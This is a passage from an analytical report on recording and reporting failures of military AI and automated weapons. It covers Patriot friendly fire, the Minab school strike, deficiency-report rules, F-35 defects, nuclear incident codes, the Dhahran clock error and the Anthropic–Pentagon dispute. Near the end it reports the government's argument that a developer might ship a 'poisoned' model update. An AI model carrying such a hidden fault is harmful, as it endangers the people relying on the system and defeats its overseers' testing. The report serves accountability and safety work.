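Commanders now wanted another check before Patriot fired. They told batteries to keep their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. In early April the system reported another false ballistic missile track, which Hawley attributes to radar interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Near the ballistic missile's expected position, the interceptor switched to its own seeker, detected a US Navy F/A-18 and hit it, killing the pilot. Hawley doubts that the crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

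An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it judged that there was enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success overall. Over 30 days, the system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period. With some 60 Patriot units operating, there may have been millions of sightings of friendly aircraft, so even a very small error rate could lead to a death. The board found that identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had pushed through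 a robust fix. Batteries also received little information from other air defence systems. Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, which would have suited a heavy missile attack, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board recommended giving operators more control.

Hawley traced that trust back much further. Operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified some of the objects it tracked, but developers did not fully correct the problem and operators' training did not cover it. There were also anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army was very pleased with Patriot after that war, and then staffed it with less experienced crews and trained them less. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that some of the skills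 needed to track aircraft had atrophied during 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles. Hawley had warned of the danger in an unpublished 1992 paper, and one of the Army's investigators later told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

Hawley had a professional interest in being proved right, but the Defense Science Board also criticised the automatic protocol and the training behind it. Hawley concluded in 2017 that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. By then the Army had begun teaching crews how to question Patriot's classifications, but had not lengthened their training much. Hawley was no longer sure what training would be adequate, because people are bad at staying vigilant for hours in case a machine makes a mistake.

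The technical causes remain partly in dispute. Theodore Postol, a physicist and missile defence critic at MIT, told MIT Technology Review that radars placed too close together had probably created false targets and that the interceptors' homing was also at fault. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, blamed the software. Raytheon, which made Patriot, emphasised problems outside its product. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and according to its public summary there was often "insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure".

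### Minab and the problem of attribution

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the American war with Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyiba primary school in Minab, next to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. Many people suspected AI, because American forces were using Maven, which included Claude, to help choose targets.

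Accounts of what the AI did differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Neither account establishes that Claude or Maven picked the school.

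Most of the reporting suggests that the cause was old data. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* cites sources who said that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, drew up the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Just Security reports a preliminary finding that the agency's outdated coding of the target caused the error. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen in systems that were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder.

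There is also evidence of a human decision. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, CNN, July 2026) cites sources who said that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the compound had probably been on a target list that people had built up over decades. Albergotti argued that AI might have prevented the strike by comparing old and new satellite images, which showed added walls and a separate entrance.

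Nearly all of this comes from unnamed sources, some of them in institutions that share the blame. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the government had released no formal findings more than 120 days after the strike. An outside officer had given Central Command a report in April, but nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official told Cohen that the investigation was meant to replace that review. Members of Congress were still asking for the results. The annual defence bill that passed the House Armed Services Committee would require reporting on the investigation, according to the committee Democrats' *Minority Summary for the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*.

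On this evidence, AI's part in the strike is unresolved. Stale data and human haste are much better supported as causes, but the explanations can overlap. Software could have ranked an old entry highly without adding any error, or produced targets faster than people could check them. Whether either would be an AI failure depends partly on what users had been told the system would check. An investigator would want to know whether the site was on the list before any AI handled it, what the screen showed about the age of the data, and who dismissed the warnings.

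An operator can't settle such questions during an operation and should record what happened without waiting for an answer. The operator also doesn't have to decide whether the event meets a legal definition of a covered AI incident. The operator only needs to write down what the system showed and what people did, and to put any theory about the cause in a separate paragraph.

### What a usable record holds

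Consider again the crew whose image detector began labelling ambulances as military trucks after an update, and suppose the errors happen at dusk. The table shows what the crew might record about one error. All the details are invented.

| Item | Example entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Time and place | 18:42 local time, 20 minutes after sunset, northern road | Finds the right log entries and shows the light |
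| Model and software version | Detector 4.2, installed three days ago; display software 7.0 | The fault may lie in either, or have arrived with the update |
| Input | Original video at full resolution, with sensor type and range | Engineers can run the same images again |
| Output | "Military truck", with the box drawn on the image | Preserves the exact error |
| Stated confidence | 0.91 | Shows whether the system gave any sign of doubt |
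| Settings | Alert threshold 0.80; low-light mode off | A setting may have caused or hidden the error |
| Operator action | Enlarged the image, saw a red crescent, rejected the label | Shows what stopped the error from causing harm |
| Outcome | Second camera confirmed an ambulance; no action against it | Says how anyone knows the label was wrong |
| Preserved logs | File names, where they are, when the system will delete them | Lets someone secure the evidence in time |

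The system's settings can be essential to explaining a failure. For example, an investigator can't make sense of the F/A-18 shootdown without knowing that the batteries were in automatic mode when the order to ready the launchers arrived. An investigator can take a confidence score of 0.91 to mean that the system is right 91 percent of the time only if testing has shown that its scores match its results.

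For a language model, the operator should keep a fuller record of the input, including the exact prompt, any standing instructions and every document that the software supplied to the model. The operator should also save the original output, because the same prompt may produce a different answer the next time. For an agent, the record should also include each action it took and the permissions it had. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the military to preserve models' written reasoning as well. This can help an investigator, but it may not show how the model reached its answer.

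Turri notes that aviation reports cover the whole journey, from loading to disembarkation. An AI failure record should similarly start no later than the last update before the failure and include any changes people made in response, since a hasty correction can introduce another fault. Turri also suggests linking incident reports to a register that lists each system's purpose, its inputs and who is responsible for it. An operator in a hurry could then enter the system's identifier instead of these details.

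The original images may be more highly classified than anything the crew has to say about them, so they belong in a separate addendum.

### Six errors in a hundred

Now suppose that the detector's documentation gives an error rate of 2 percent. The crew checks the labels on 100 ambulances and finds six wrong, when it would expect about two. If the true rate is 2 percent and the errors are independent of one another, the chance of six or more is

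P(X ≥ 6) = 1 − Σ C(100, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(100 − k), summed over k from 0 to 5,

which comes to about 0.0155, or 1.5 percent. That looks like strong evidence of a fault. But if 50 crews each check 100 ambulances, the chance that at least one of them sees six or more errors is

1 − (1 − 0.0155)^50 ≈ 0.54.

Even if the detector works as described, the chance that at least one crew will get this result is therefore slightly over 50%. A crew that sees six errors knows only its own count, which is enough to justify a report but does not prove a fault.

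The crew can learn more by deciding in advance to check the next 100 ambulances. If it again finds six or more errors, luck becomes a poor explanation, because this time nobody picked the crew out for its unusual result. A lower count would not rule out a rise in the error rate. Even if the true rate had tripled to 6 percent, a new sample of 100 would contain six or more errors only about 56 percent of the time.

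The pattern of errors may be more informative than the total. Suppose 20 of the original 100 sightings were at dusk, and five of the six errors were among them. If the error rate were a uniform 2 percent, the chance of five or more errors in 20 sightings would be about 4 in 100,000. The crew noticed the dusk pattern only after seeing the errors, and could just as easily have noticed one involving rain, distance or camera angle. But even if 50 crews each looked for 20 such patterns, the chance that any of them would find a result this unlikely by luck would be less than 4 percent, so something is probably wrong at dusk.

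The documentation could still be accurate. If dusk images made up 4 percent of the developer's test set and the detector got a quarter of them wrong, those errors would add only one percentage point to its overall error rate. That rate could be 2 percent even if the detector mislabels one ambulance in four at dusk, so the crew should report its counts separately for each condition.

The arithmetic also depends on counting errors correctly. Six mislabelled frames of the same ambulance are closer to one error than to six. A crew that records only the mistakes cannot calculate an error rate, because it does not know how many labels were right. A stated error rate of 2 percent for all vehicles is weak evidence of the rate for ambulances, which may have been rare in the test.

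### When logs fail or become evidence against the operator

Automatic logs can save the operator much of this work, but they may be incomplete. The system may overwrite old files before anyone asks for them, keep the label but discard the image, or leave out the software version. If the clocks in the camera, the model and the display show different times, an investigator may be unable to match an output to what the operator saw. After a serious error, the operator should first ask whoever runs the system to suspend deletion.

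A record may also survive without reaching anyone who can use it, as happened to the analyst's note on Minab. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. Central Command then restricted the interview material to a handful of officers, Cohen's sources said, although it might have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid another mistake.

Logs can also show how long an operator looked at an image before approving a label, whether they opened the original and how often they reject the machine's advice. These records help detect automation bias, such as when a crew approves every label within two seconds without really checking. But a commander could use the same figures to rank or punish operators. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend both auditable logs and a named person who is accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends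 lethal force. There are good reasons for both measures, but operators who know about them will see the log as possible evidence against themselves.

Such evidence can be misleading. A log of the F/A-18 engagement could show that the information needed to stop it was available, but would show much less about how that information looked to a tactical director with seconds to act and a crew that had learned to trust the system. If operators expect their superiors to judge them on this evidence, some will open images just to look diligent, and others will keep quiet about errors they caught late, adding to under-reporting.

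Turri proposes a de-identified channel so that people can describe failures without fear of repercussions. Even with names removed, an attached log with an exact time and a workstation number would immediately identify someone in a small crew. Units can reduce this risk by keeping operators' identities in a separate file and stating in advance who may open it and for what purpose. Operators who distrust those rules should not keep their own copy of a classified log to protect themselves, because doing so without authorisation may be a crime.

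## Sending a fault report and getting a fix in time

A crew that has recorded its image detector's errors still has to get the record to people who can change the software. In the US military, the usual route is a deficiency report, a formal report that equipment or software is faulty. The offices that handle it can follow every rule and still send the crew nothing useful for weeks. A short warning about how to use the system safely can arrive much sooner. A specific one-sentence warning would probably have kept a missile battery working at Dhahran in 1991.

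### From the form to the final reply

The Defense Logistics Agency's *Product Quality Deficiency Reporting* (2025), a chapter of the Pentagon's logistics manual, sets out the current procedure. Units must report any new or newly reworked government-owned product that does not do what it should, even if the cause is software or the item is cheap or still usable.

The operator describes the fault on Standard Form 368 or in an electronic system such as the Joint Deficiency Reporting System. The form has space for what is wrong, what happened beforehand, the probable cause, any action taken and recommendations. The operator also sets the faulty item aside as evidence. If supporting documents are missing, officials may close the case without an investigation. Some contracts don't require contractors to file these reports, so government representatives must file for them.

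The originating point, an office that may be the operator's own, checks the report and assigns a category. *Standard Form 368* (General Services Administration, 2011) defines a Category I deficiency as one that could cause loss of life or the catastrophic failure of a major weapon system. Category II is everything else. The Defense Logistics Agency also counts any defect that adversely affects safety as Category I. A unit has 24 hours from discovery to report a Category I deficiency and three calendar days for Category II, or until the next operating day if it finds the fault on a weekend or holiday.

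The report then goes to a screening point, which decides whether it is complete and valid. Screeners can close a report they consider invalid, as long as they explain why, and they can change its category. They do not need the operator's consent, although a sender can ask for reconsideration.

A valid report goes to the action point, the office responsible for the item. Its staff look for the cause themselves or bring in a support point, which deals with the contractor. They are also supposed to alert other organisations that may have the same item and, when necessary, ask them to suspend or inspect it. Both offices must send an interim reply within 20 days for Category I and 30 days for Category II.

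Those time limits apply only to replies, not to the fix. The agency treats its processing times as standards and tells offices not to close a case early to meet them. An office that is running late sends an interim reply explaining the delay. This is sensible because a rushed investigation may miss the cause, but it gives the operator no date by which the system will be safe to use.

To close a case, investigators enter a nine-character code for who was responsible, how severe the defect was, what caused it and what they did about it. The final reply goes back to the sender through the screening point. When a report crosses from one service to another, each office may communicate directly only with its neighbours in the chain, so the operator seldom hears from whoever is examining the fault. Contact with a company's engineers needs separate arrangements. A sender who thinks the fix has not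 worked should object promptly, because the Defense Logistics Agency will not reopen a case if nobody responds to the final reply within 180 days. After that, the sender has to file a new report that cites the old one.

### Where an AI failure fits badly

The procedure is designed for physical items that can be stored. The originating point holds the faulty item until instructions arrive, and normally nobody may repair it for 30 days. If the mission cannot wait, the unit must keep photographs or test reports instead. An AI model can be lost in the next update, so the crew should ask the programme office to keep a copy of the exact version that failed.

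A report of an AI failure could also be rejected under these rules. They cover government-owned products, but the government may only rent a model that a unit uses as a cloud service. They also exclude items that fail because of "improper operation", so an official who believes the operator wrote a bad prompt could close the report without examining the model, much as the Bureau of Ordnance blamed submarine crews when its torpedoes failed.

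The department treats deficiency reports as controlled unclassified information, a category for material that is sensitive but not classified, so the crew cannot attach a Secret image to one. The crew can instead file a sanitised report, rewritten for people with lower or no clearance, and tell the screening point which office holds the classified evidence.

A Category I report needs a written justification in the description of the fault. A screener who has never seen the system in use may take "The detector labels ambulances as military trucks" for a quality problem. The crew should add that another crew relying on the label could fire on an ambulance.

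A rule for handling reports of missing part markings would also work well for AI failures. If a missing marking does not affect how an item works, officials may close the first report as an isolated incident, but any later report of the same problem requires a full technical evaluation. Matching reports of an AI failure from two crews likewise deserve an investigation, even if neither crew could prove the fault alone.

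### Reports and repairs on the F-35

The F-35 fighter, which depends heavily on software, provides some of the best public figures on how this system works in practice. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that units were still finding production defects after 13 years of production, and that a Marine squadron in California found them in newly delivered aircraft.

*F-35 Lightning II*, a report by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), covers the year to the end of September 2025. Test crews wrote 17 deficiency reports that year about the performance of one software version, including six in Category I. Many of the 17 concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E took this as a sign that the programme had not tested its updates well enough to find out what they broke. The programme had planned three iterations of this version and needed at least 13. It had meant to release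 the software to ordinary units in March 2023, but had still not done so by the end of September 2025.

Some faults were never reported. When an F-35's mission systems become unstable, the pilot may have to reset them in flight, which could have severe consequences in combat. DOT&E found that pilots had historically under-reported these resets after landing, and the maintenance system could not log them automatically. The official reliability figures therefore understate the problem. DOT&E had recommended automatic recording in each of its three previous annual reports.

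A programme office can also leave known defects unrepaired for years. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* counted 830 requests from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, to deliver aircraft that did not fully meet the contract. In March 2025, 475 of them were still open, some after 15 years, and the programme had no specific date for closing them. These requests are not operators' reports, and many came from durability tests.

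A fault may also remain after its report is marked "closed". The F-35 programme closes some of these requests when Lockheed Martin has built the fix into new aircraft and started to fix the delivered ones, so an aircraft in service may still have the defect. It closes others by accepting the defect in exchange for something else, such as a lower price. An operator told that an AI fault is closed should ask whether the corrected version is running on their own network.

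Public figures are hard to find on how often units miss the 24-hour limit or how often screeners downgrade a report. The department probably has the data, because its main deficiency database records statistics on reports and responses, but access to the database's management reports requires an approved account. The department could publish totals without revealing any particular weakness, and operators could then see whether urgent reports get urgent treatment.

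### Nuclear code words

Nuclear units settle many questions about urgency in advance. The Department of the Air Force's *Weapons Safety Investigations and Reports* (2024) assigns each class of event a code word, a deadline and fixed recipients.

| Code word | Kind of event | First safety report due |
|---|---|---|
| Nucflash | Could create a risk of war, such as the unauthorised launch of a nuclear-capable missile | 24 hours |
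| Broken Arrow | Serious accident without that risk, such as a burning weapon | 24 hours |
| Empty Quiver | Loss, theft or seizure of a weapon | 24 hours |
| Bent Spear | Lesser incident, such as damage that requires major rework | 24 hours |
| Dull Sword | Safety deficiency below those levels | 5 days |

Commanders must report much faster through a separate operational channel. The Department of the Air Force's *Operational Reporting* (2026) sets a goal of five minutes for a Nucflash and 15 minutes for other events of national interest. In both cases the unit posts a message in a chatroom at the national military command centre and immediately follows up by phone. Reports of interest only to the service go to its own watch cell. If the cell does not acknowledge a report within five minutes, the unit contacts its higher command centre. Commanders may not delay a report to gather more information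 or to check whether another unit has already sent one. Higher commands run exercises to check how quickly units report.

Dull Sword is the closest match to most AI failures because it covers malfunctions and doubts as well as accidents. For example, a unit must report a weapon that has been through a flood or a shock if there is any doubt about its condition. Using uncertified software on a nuclear weapon system also qualifies, as does an abnormal state for which the manual has no guidance. Faults with a known diagnosis and remedy usually don't qualify, which keeps routine repairs out of the channel.

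Local rules connect this channel to ordinary deficiency reports. Luke Air Force Base sends suspected cases to its wing safety office. At Sheppard Air Force Base (2014), a unit that filed a deficiency report on a nuclear-certified item also had to complete a Dull Sword worksheet. The safety office then decided whether the case belonged in the nuclear channel, so the person who found the fault did not have to choose the right system.

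An investigator may move a nuclear accident or incident to a more serious code word when it needs a time-critical response, but needs the Air Force Safety Center's agreement to move it to a less serious one, which makes downgrading harder than in the ordinary procedure. The Department of the Air Force also forbids using these reports to compare units statistically, because such comparisons could discourage accurate reporting.

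Air Force units report unclassified Dull Swords in the normal safety database and send classified ones over SIPRNET, the Defense Department's Secret network. For each classified report, they also create a placeholder number in the unclassified database, so people without access can see that a case exists. A similar placeholder for classified AI failures would let a programme office count them without exposing the details.

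Special access programmes have their own reporting procedure, called Crescent Edge. The caller gives a name, an office and contact numbers, but not the programme's name or any detail of what happened. The watch cell then notifies the office that controls such programmes. An AI programme could easily copy this procedure. But the programme manager decides whether an event warrants a call, so an operator cannot use the procedure to bypass a manager who does not want to report it.

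Code words speed up a report only after somebody has recognised the event. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Of Bent Spears and Broken Arrows* (2008) describes the best-known Bent Spear, in which airmen accidentally loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52 in 2007 and a crew flew them across the country. Nuclear units also have a published list of certified equipment and long reporting criteria. AI tools are more varied and their errors more ambiguous, so the categories for reporting them would have to be simpler. A proposal to sort AI incidents into three levels would be a start.

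### Dhahran, February 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery guarding the air base there did not fire. Two weeks earlier, the Army office responsible for Patriot had received data that revealed the fault. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) describes what happened in those two weeks.

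The fault was in how the computer handled time. Its clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer converted the count into seconds to predict where a missile would appear next. One tenth has no exact form in binary arithmetic, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The computer could hold only 24 binary digits, so it lost a tiny amount of time at each tick. If *t* is the number of seconds since the last restart, GAO's figures fit the formula

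clock error ≈ *t* × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ *t* × 0.00000095 seconds.

The clock error was 0.0275 seconds after eight hours and 0.3433 seconds after 100 hours. The radar checked for the incoming Scud only in a small area of sky, called the range gate, where the system predicted the missile would be. The clock error shifted that area by roughly the error multiplied by the Scud's speed, which is about 2,000 metres a second in GAO's calculations.

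| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50%, track lost |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The percentages are extrapolated from the 20 percent shift that Israeli crews recorded after eight hours. Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent. The Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived, so its shift was at least five times that limit.

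The Army had expected Patriot to operate in Europe, against aircraft, and to move after a few hours to avoid detection, but in Saudi Arabia batteries stayed in one place for long periods to protect fixed sites. American units had little data on their own performance because Patriot had no built-in recorder and US commanders had declined to attach portable ones, fearing they might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use recorders and passed the results to the Army.

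The Patriot office received the Israeli data on 11 February. Officials confirmed some loss of accuracy and quickly wrote a correction, which they released on 16 February. But they thought the Israeli experience was atypical and assumed that other crews did not run their systems for eight hours at a time. They never calculated how long a battery could run before it became useless. The answer was available from the Israeli figure. If eight hours produced a 20 percent shift, a 50 percent shift would take

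8 × 50 ÷ 20 = 20 hours.

In a message on 21 February, the office warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and promised a software change, but it did not define "very long". Officials thought more detail was unnecessary because they presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. Because the new software had to wait for air and ground transport in a war zone, it did not reach Dhahran until 26 February, ten days after its release and one day after the attack.

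Crews did not need the new software to avoid the failure, because restarting the system set the clock back to zero. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds. One message would therefore have been enough:

> Switch the system off and on again at least every eight hours. After 20 hours of continuous running, it cannot track a Scud.

Three restarts a day would have taken at most four and a half minutes, about 0.3 percent of the battery's time, while each software update took the system out of service for at least one to two hours. The message could also have arrived very late and still worked. The 100-hour run had begun by about 21 February, the day of the vague warning, but a restart at any time in the 20 hours before the attack would have kept the error below the limit when the Scud arrived. The battery might still have missed, but it would have been able to track the missile and fire.

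Today's deadlines would not have guaranteed a better result. If a unit had filed the Israeli data as a Category I deficiency on 11 February, the action point's first interim reply would have been due by 3 March, six days after the deaths. The duty to alert other users might have produced an earlier warning, but only a specific warning would have helped. The officials who knew about the fault needed to ask crews how long their batteries were running, or state in the warning how many hours were too many.

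### What to do while an AI fix is on its way

The Army had a correction five days after it received the Israeli data, but an AI correction may take longer. Engineers can sometimes fix the software around a model with an ordinary patch, but a fault in the model itself may require retraining, as it would with Claude. For the ambulance detector, the developer would need to collect dusk images, label them, train a new version and send it for testing. Somebody would then have to move it onto the classified network.

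Retraining may also create new errors. Suppose the developer adds dusk images and the crew runs its 100 saved sightings through the new version. It corrects all five dusk errors but mislabels three daytime ambulances that the old version identified correctly, so the total falls from six errors to four. But crews have learned to be careful at dusk and to trust the labels by day, so the three new errors may be more dangerous than the five old ones. The F-35 test crews found the same kind of problem when updates broke functions that had worked before. A programme office should therefore test a corrected model on cases the old one got right as well as on the reported failures.

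Several measures can protect users in the meantime.

| Measure | Example for the detector | How quickly it can start | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage warning | Check every vehicle label by eye at dusk | As fast as a message can travel | Relies on busy people to remember it |
| Restriction | Turn off vehicle labels at dusk | Quickly, if the software has a setting for it | Loses correct labels too |
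| Rollback | Return to the version before the update | Quickly, if someone kept that version | Brings back its old faults |
| Suspension | Stop using the detector | At once | Loses everything the detector does |

A usage warning is usually the best first step because it needs no new software. It should state the condition, the action and how long the instruction lasts. A crew can follow an instruction such as "From sunset until full darkness, do not act on a vehicle label until you have checked the original image", whereas "Performance may degrade in low light" repeats the Army's mistake of being too vague. Automation bias will weaken any warning over time, so the programme office should display it on the screen beside the labels if it can.

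A restriction is more reliable and may remove less useful output than it seems. Of the crew's 100 ambulance sightings, 20 were at dusk, and those included five of the six errors, so turning off vehicle labels at dusk would have removed most of the errors but only a fifth of the labels. The F-35 programme did something similar on a larger scale. To make the software stable on new hardware, it produced a reduced version that disabled some combat functions. The services used aircraft with that version for training while the developer worked on the rest.

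Rollback makes sense only if the update caused the fault. Somebody can check this quickly by running the crew's saved images through the old version and comparing the results. If the old version also mislabels ambulances at dusk, rolling back won't fix the problem. To make rollback possible, the programme office has to keep earlier approved versions on the network, ready to load. It must also know whether the old version has security holes that the update closed. Units that use a language model may have rewritten their prompts and connected tools for the new version, and these may work badly with the old one.

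### Who may stop a system, and at what cost

Before an AI tool fails, the unit using it should know who is allowed to stop it. A commander can stop its use in one unit sooner than the programme office can withdraw it everywhere, but either may have reasons to keep it running.

The F-35's operational test team, for example, is outside the programme office and has the power to stop testing. In February 2024 it stopped its testing of the new software, citing critical Category I deficiencies and poor stability. It allowed limited testing to resume in October. Full testing of this version did not begin until September 2025, 19 months after the stop, and no new combat capability reached the fleet in fiscal year 2025. Most of that delay was due to the software rather than the team's decision, because testing software that kept failing would have revealed little about its performance in combat. Stopping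 a test is much easier than withdrawing a tool that units are using in a war.

Suspending a faulty system loses only what the system still adds to what people can do without it. At Dhahran, the battery contributed nothing against Scuds after its first 20 hours. Switching it off for 90 seconds after that would have lost no protection against them, but a crew that believed the system was working would have seen 90 seconds without protection. Commanders who haven't been told how bad a fault is can overestimate the harm of a suspension in the same way.

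Commanders can also underestimate the harm of suspending an AI tool. If a detector examines thousands of images a day for a small team of analysts, suspending it may mean that nobody looks at most of them. A missed missile launcher could kill more people than a wrong label would. The fair comparison is between the detector and the analysts working alone, who also make mistakes and may be out of practice, as Patriot crews were at tracking aircraft by 2003. Units that regularly rehearse without their AI tools will find it easier to stop using them, and their commanders will have a better idea of what they would lose.

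The nuclear rule on downgrading suggests a way to divide the authority to stop and restart a tool. Any operator could stop a tool on their own workstation for a few hours, and a watch supervisor could do the same for the whole unit. Restarting it before someone has examined the fault would require the agreement of a person who is not responsible for the mission. Stops should be short and cover only the affected function, because many alarms will be false and because an enemy who learned that a few strange errors could shut down a system would try to cause them.

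Secrecy may still slow the warning to other units. The Department of the Air Force lets commanders weigh the risks and change how they transmit classified information in combat when speed matters more than security. The wording of the warning can also reduce the problem. Iraq would have learned very little from "Restart every eight hours", whereas an enemy could learn from a warning about dusk when to move vehicles. The programme office could instead order crews to check every vehicle label by eye at all hours. The ambulance crew would have about five times as much checking to do, but the office could send the order to more people without revealing the weakness.

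## Reaching the developer across the classification boundary

A unit can follow a usage warning or go back to an older version of the model without the developer's help. Retraining the model usually requires the developer, whose engineers work outside the classified network and need to know what went wrong. The images or prompts that would show them are normally secret, so either an engineer with the right clearance has to go to the evidence, or somebody has to prepare a version of it that can leave the network.

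### What a developer can see

The best public evidence comes from the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, because it considered Claude unsafe for both. In early 2026 the government ordered agencies to stop using Claude and blacklisted the company. In the lawsuits that followed, both sides had to explain how much control a developer keeps once its model is on a classified network.

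Emil Michael, the department's under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, wrote on 2 March that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation. He repeated the warning in a declaration on 17 March. A second declaration a week later discussed only the risk in model updates, a change the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted when it listed the government's shifting reasons. Government lawyers later argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version, and that real-time access was not the department's true concern. Yet Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that in May the Pentagon was still telling another court that the company might shut Claude off at any time. A supplier can refuse to provide the next model, but that is different from switching off the one in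 use.

Anthropic cannot read the department's prompts or change a deployed model. According to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), it also cannot enforce its usage restrictions technically, because they exist only in a contract. Anthropic obtained Top Secret clearances for its facilities and personnel after 18 months of vetting, but these did not give anyone at the company access to a deployed model or its logs.

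On both accounts, a correction has to arrive by the route the department says it distrusts, because Anthropic trains the replacement for a faulty model. The safeguard is the government's testing, which Anthropic neither carries out nor supervises. According to the court record, a deployed Claude model cannot change or degrade by itself. If errors rise when nobody has installed a new version, the first places to look are the data, the instructions and the surrounding software.

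Courts have reached opposite results on two designations the department made under different statutes. The California ruling in August concerned one, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other. The majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a database of court cases. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

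The appeals court had asked both sides how Claude works once deployed, but its judges divided over the meaning of the statute. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, sets out their reasoning. The majority held that a company can be a supply chain risk because of what it does, whatever its motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned with hostile acts carried out by deception. She objected that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the department finds unreasonable.

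This could discourage a developer from acting on a fault report. Suppose its engineers learn that a model misreads a certain kind of intercept and want the department to stop using it for that task until they have a replacement. The developer could probably issue a warning safely, since that leaves the decision to the department. But its lawyers might now worry that imposing a contractual limit would get the company blacklisted.

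A presidential memorandum of June 2026 adds to the pressure by requiring the department to end contracts with companies that limit what it can do with their technology, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, but the article also criticises the idea that companies should decide such policy.

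### What the contracts are known to say

Much less is public about the agreements the department announced in May 2026 with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Vincent reported that the companies agreed to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use", which is close to the wording Anthropic had refused. WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026) reports that officials did not specify when the systems would start running, what the contracts were worth or which models would go first.

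Most of the terms on logs, updates and company staff are therefore unknown. OpenAI is a partial exception, because its cloud-only arrangement and cleared staff suggest that it can see more of how its models are used than Anthropic could. Those staff may still not be allowed to read an operator's prompt or see the images behind a bad answer. Several of the eight companies also supply computing to others, so the company that holds the logs may not be the one that can retrain the model.

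A programme office can settle much of this before it signs a contract. The contract should state who stores prompts, images and outputs, how long they keep them and who may read them after a failure. It should also give the government the right to use its own data for repairs. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon often cannot train AI on data from its own operations because its contracts do not secure the rights to that data. Without that right, a crew could save hundreds of dusk images and then find that nobody may use them to correct the detector.

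Updates need equal care, because if officials treat a corrected model as a new system, certifying it could take longer than retraining it. The department wants new models in use within 30 days of release, but Kane and Chaudhry report that certifying a system as secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months.

### Taking the engineer to the evidence

An engineer who sits beside the operator gets the most complete evidence. The engineer can watch the original video, check the settings and see how the crew uses the tool, and nobody has to decide which details to remove. The engineer may also notice a fault that the crew no longer mentions because everyone has learned to work around it.

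But cleared engineers are scarce. According to Kane and Chaudhry, an engineer waits most of a year for a clearance before starting meaningful work. A clearance also does not establish a need to know, so a special access programme may still exclude a cleared engineer. The people a company sends to units are often field staff who know the product well but did not train the model. They may fully understand the fault and still be unable to describe it to the colleagues who could correct it.

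Debugging inside the network makes better use of the few cleared engineers. The programme office sets up a copy of the system, separate from the one crews rely on, and keeps the failed inputs there. Engineers then change one thing at a time. For the ambulance detector, they could turn on low-light mode, go back to the previous version or bypass the display software, and see which change removes the error. The secret images stay on the network, and one engineer can examine reports from many units.

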